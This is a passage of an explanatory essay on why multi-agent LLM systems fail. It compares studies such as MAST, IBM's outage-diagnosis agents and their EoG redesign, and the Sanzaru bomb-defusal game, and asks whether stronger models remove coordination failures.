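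Percentages of failed runs can make a failure mode look more persistent than it is, because a stronger model fails less often. Suppose Gemini fails in 25 of 100 runs and GPT-OSS in 85 (invented numbers). Incorrect verification would then occur in about 17 of Gemini's failed runs and 80 of GPT-OSS's. Switching to Gemini would prevent most of these verification failures, but incorrect verification would still be the most common problem in its failed runs.

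A failure mode can also persist without doing much harm. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Gemini repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Repeating a step can be useful, as when an engineer checks a measurement again to see whether a service has recovered. Sebin and colleagues suggest that Gemini sometimes fails because it doesn't repeat its checks enough.

Their recommended repairs depend on the model. For Gemini, they would require evidence from outside the model, such as a cleared alert, before the agent may finish. They would let ordinary software control when Kimi stops, because it often stopped too early or failed to recognise that it should stop. They would manage GPT-OSS's history more strictly, because it lost track of the alerts it was investigating. A developer who copied a repair from a team using a different model might fix a problem that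 their own system doesn't have.

The IBM researchers then changed the architecture and kept the models. In the new design, called EoG, a program decides which component to examine next, keeps the records and determines when to stop. The model only judges one component at a time, from limited evidence. The table shows the share of true causes found in at least two of three attempts, across 35 outages.

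| Model | Original agent | EoG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.7% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3% | 94.3% |

The gap between the best and worst of these models shrank from 68.6 points to 5.7. Most of GPT-OSS's failures in the original design had an architectural cause as well as a model cause, since changing either the model to Gemini or the design to EoG would have prevented many of them. Someone who saw only the original design's results could easily have concluded that GPT-OSS was incapable of the task.

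Describing EoG's procedure in the original agent's prompt didn't make the agent reliable. Gemini found the cause in exactly one of three attempts for 71.4% of cases, and in no attempts for the rest. The researchers conclude that the model couldn't reliably manage the whole investigation while reasoning about its contents.

EoG is designed for systems whose components form a known network, so gains this large may not carry over to other work. The choice of model also still matters in the new design, since MiniMax M2.1 reached only 77.1%. The researchers credit EoG with eliminating MAST's design and verification failures, but the scores in the table measure only the final diagnoses, so they can't show which failure modes disappeared.

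### Newer models

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a MAST profile of a multi-agent system running on the newest flagship models. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder date from 2024, and Google has since followed Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The MAST results therefore can't establish how often each failure mode occurs in current systems.

The closest substitute is a game in *Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026) in which three agents defuse a bomb. One agent can see the bomb but can't hear. Another has the manual but can communicate only through hand symbols. The third can cut the wires but can't see. The agents have to agree on what the symbols mean and pass the right instruction to the agent with the cutters. All three run on the same model, and *Sanzaru* tests seven models in this fixed design.

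Success rates ranged from 20% for Qwen 3.8 Flash to 86% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Li and colleagues divide the 771 failures into eight modes, such as having no shared code, telling the wrong teammate, and acting before anyone has worked out an answer. They attribute about 60% of all the failures to communication, but that share may differ between models.

All seven models had their lowest success rate on one of the same two groups of puzzles. In one group, the team had to act while a light was a particular colour, and in the other, it had to remember a sequence of flashes. No model reached 50% on the memory puzzles. Gemini solved only 37% of them, although it solved every puzzle in three of the other groups.

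The failures on the memory puzzles probably have an architectural cause, because the software removes the early flashes from the agents' history before the agents need them. A single GPT-5.6 Luna agent with all the information and the cutters scored 44.4% on the standard memory puzzles, no better than the team. A stronger model might work around this limit by noting the flashes and repeating the note, but keeping the full history would be a more direct fix.

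On the other puzzles, dividing the information among agents caused most of the failures. Luna solved 90% of all the puzzles alone and 41% as a team. Luna alone could therefore solve most of the puzzles that its team failed, although the team also had to communicate under much harder rules than most real systems do.

The ranking of the models is less informative because Li and colleagues turned off extended reasoning for DeepSeek, Claude and Qwen to save money. When they allowed Qwen unlimited reasoning, its success rate rose from 20.4% to 59.7%, a larger difference than most of the gaps between models.

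Newer models still fail often at diagnosing outages. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, adapted IBM's outage tasks and found that the leading model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only 47%. The score measures success, so it shows that failures persist but not which failure modes do. It also isn't comparable with Gemini's 75.5%, because the tasks and scoring differ.

### Whether stronger models remove coordination failures

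Cemri and colleagues' open-model results support the optimistic view that coordination failures disappear as models improve. When Qwen replaced CodeLlama, labels for inter-agent misalignment fell from 279 to 34 in ChatDev and from 139 to 32 in MetaGPT. Of the 28 comparisons of a single failure mode within one framework, the count fell in 26, stayed at zero in one, and rose only for premature termination in MetaGPT.

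Cemri and colleagues plausibly trace many of these failures to a weak "theory of mind", the ability to work out what someone else knows or needs. They doubt that better message formats alone will solve this, and expect solutions to combine better architectures with models trained to communicate. Their conjecture that better models won't remove every failure mode is thus compatible with a large reduction in this category.

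Premature termination supports the opposing view, that stronger models replace one set of failures with another. But a failure's share of the labels can rise without that failure becoming more common. In MetaGPT, verification problems rose from 24% of labels with CodeLlama to 61% with Qwen only because other kinds of failure became rarer.

Label counts can also hide a real shift, because a fixed list of failure categories may not include a stronger model's new failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* acknowledges that its categories depend on the models and designs that produced its traces. A drop in labeled failures is therefore weaker evidence of improvement than a rise in the success rate.

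*CRAFT* (2026) describes a failure that model weakness alone doesn't explain. Several "directors", each with a partial view, tell a builder how to assemble a structure. The directors sometimes ask the builder to remove blocks more often than a perfect planner would, and the builder then spends its turns on conflicting corrections. This excess separated leading commercial models from open ones more clearly than any other measure, and it was associated with worse decisions. Gemini 3 Flash did best of the 15 models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini did worse than most open models.

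*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) similarly found that larger open models didn't always coordinate better than smaller ones. Tasks in which one agent finished what another had started were easier than tasks that required agents to act at exactly the same time. Coordination therefore involves several skills, and a new model may improve some more than others.

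Two other studies reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether gaps in the models' capabilities cause the failures. *CooperBench* (2026) tested five models on programming in pairs. Even when the agents told each other their plans, they often broke their commitments or failed to anticipate what their partner would do, which the study describes as capability gaps. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tested 11 models from seven providers and traced failures to a breakdown in conversation that begins when agents fail to establish common ground. It argues that the problem has too simple a fix to be one of capability.

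An easy repair shows that the model was already capable of the right behaviour, but not that a different model would have needed the repair.

Sharing a model may even help agents coordinate. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), pairs of agents had to interpret signals without agreeing on their meaning beforehand. The agents tended to choose an arbitrary meaning and then treat it as the only natural one. Most failures, in both a simple game and more complex tasks, happened because the two agents had assumed different meanings. Two copies of one model might make the same assumption and so understand each other. If that is common, mixing models to reduce correlated errors could also cause misunderstandings.

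Even if better models remove most coordination failures from today's tasks, developers may not see fewer failures in practice, because they tend to give better models harder work. In the bomb game, Gemini 3.8 Flash won 91.7% of the standard puzzles but only 75.0% of those that combined several difficulties. The failure rate tripled with the same model, roles and ways of communicating.
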